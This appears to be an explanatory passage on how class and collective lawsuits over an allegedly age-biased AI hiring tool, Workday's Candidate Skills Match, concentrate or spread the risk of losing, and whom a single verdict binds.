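When one model makes or influences decisions about everyone, one trial can settle whether it is unfair. This helps people whose claims are too small to pursue alone, but it also makes many people's claims depend on a single result.

Suppose a hiring tool discriminates. A combined case with good lawyers and plenty of data has a 70% chance of proving it, while ten smaller cases about the same tool, with less money and evidence, each have a 30% chance. The average claimant is much more likely to win in the combined case. But the chance that no court recognises the discrimination is 30% with one trial, compared with 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, with ten independent ones. Real cases are less independent, because judges read each other's decisions, and lawyers might be unwilling to take most of the ten.

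The single case may also depend on one legal team. In January 2026 a judge accused Mobley's lawyers of unreasonable delays, which they disputed. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026) reports that they were discussing help from other lawyers, including the AARP Foundation, the charitable arm of an organisation for older Americans. If forty employers faced separate lawsuits, a slow legal team would delay only its own case.

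Whom the decision binds also depends on the type of group case. If Workday wins at trial against the age collective, the decision binds the people who joined, and others can still sue. If it wins against a certified class, the decision can also bind members who never took part, unless they opted out where the rules allowed it. People who can still sue may struggle to find a lawyer after a well-funded case has failed.

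A win for the applicants could also help other people sue Workday over the same version of Candidate Skills Match. If Workday fully contests whether the tool disadvantages older applicants and loses, courts may prevent it from contesting the issue again when new plaintiffs sue. A similar finding against one Wal-Mart store manager would have done little to help employees at other stores.
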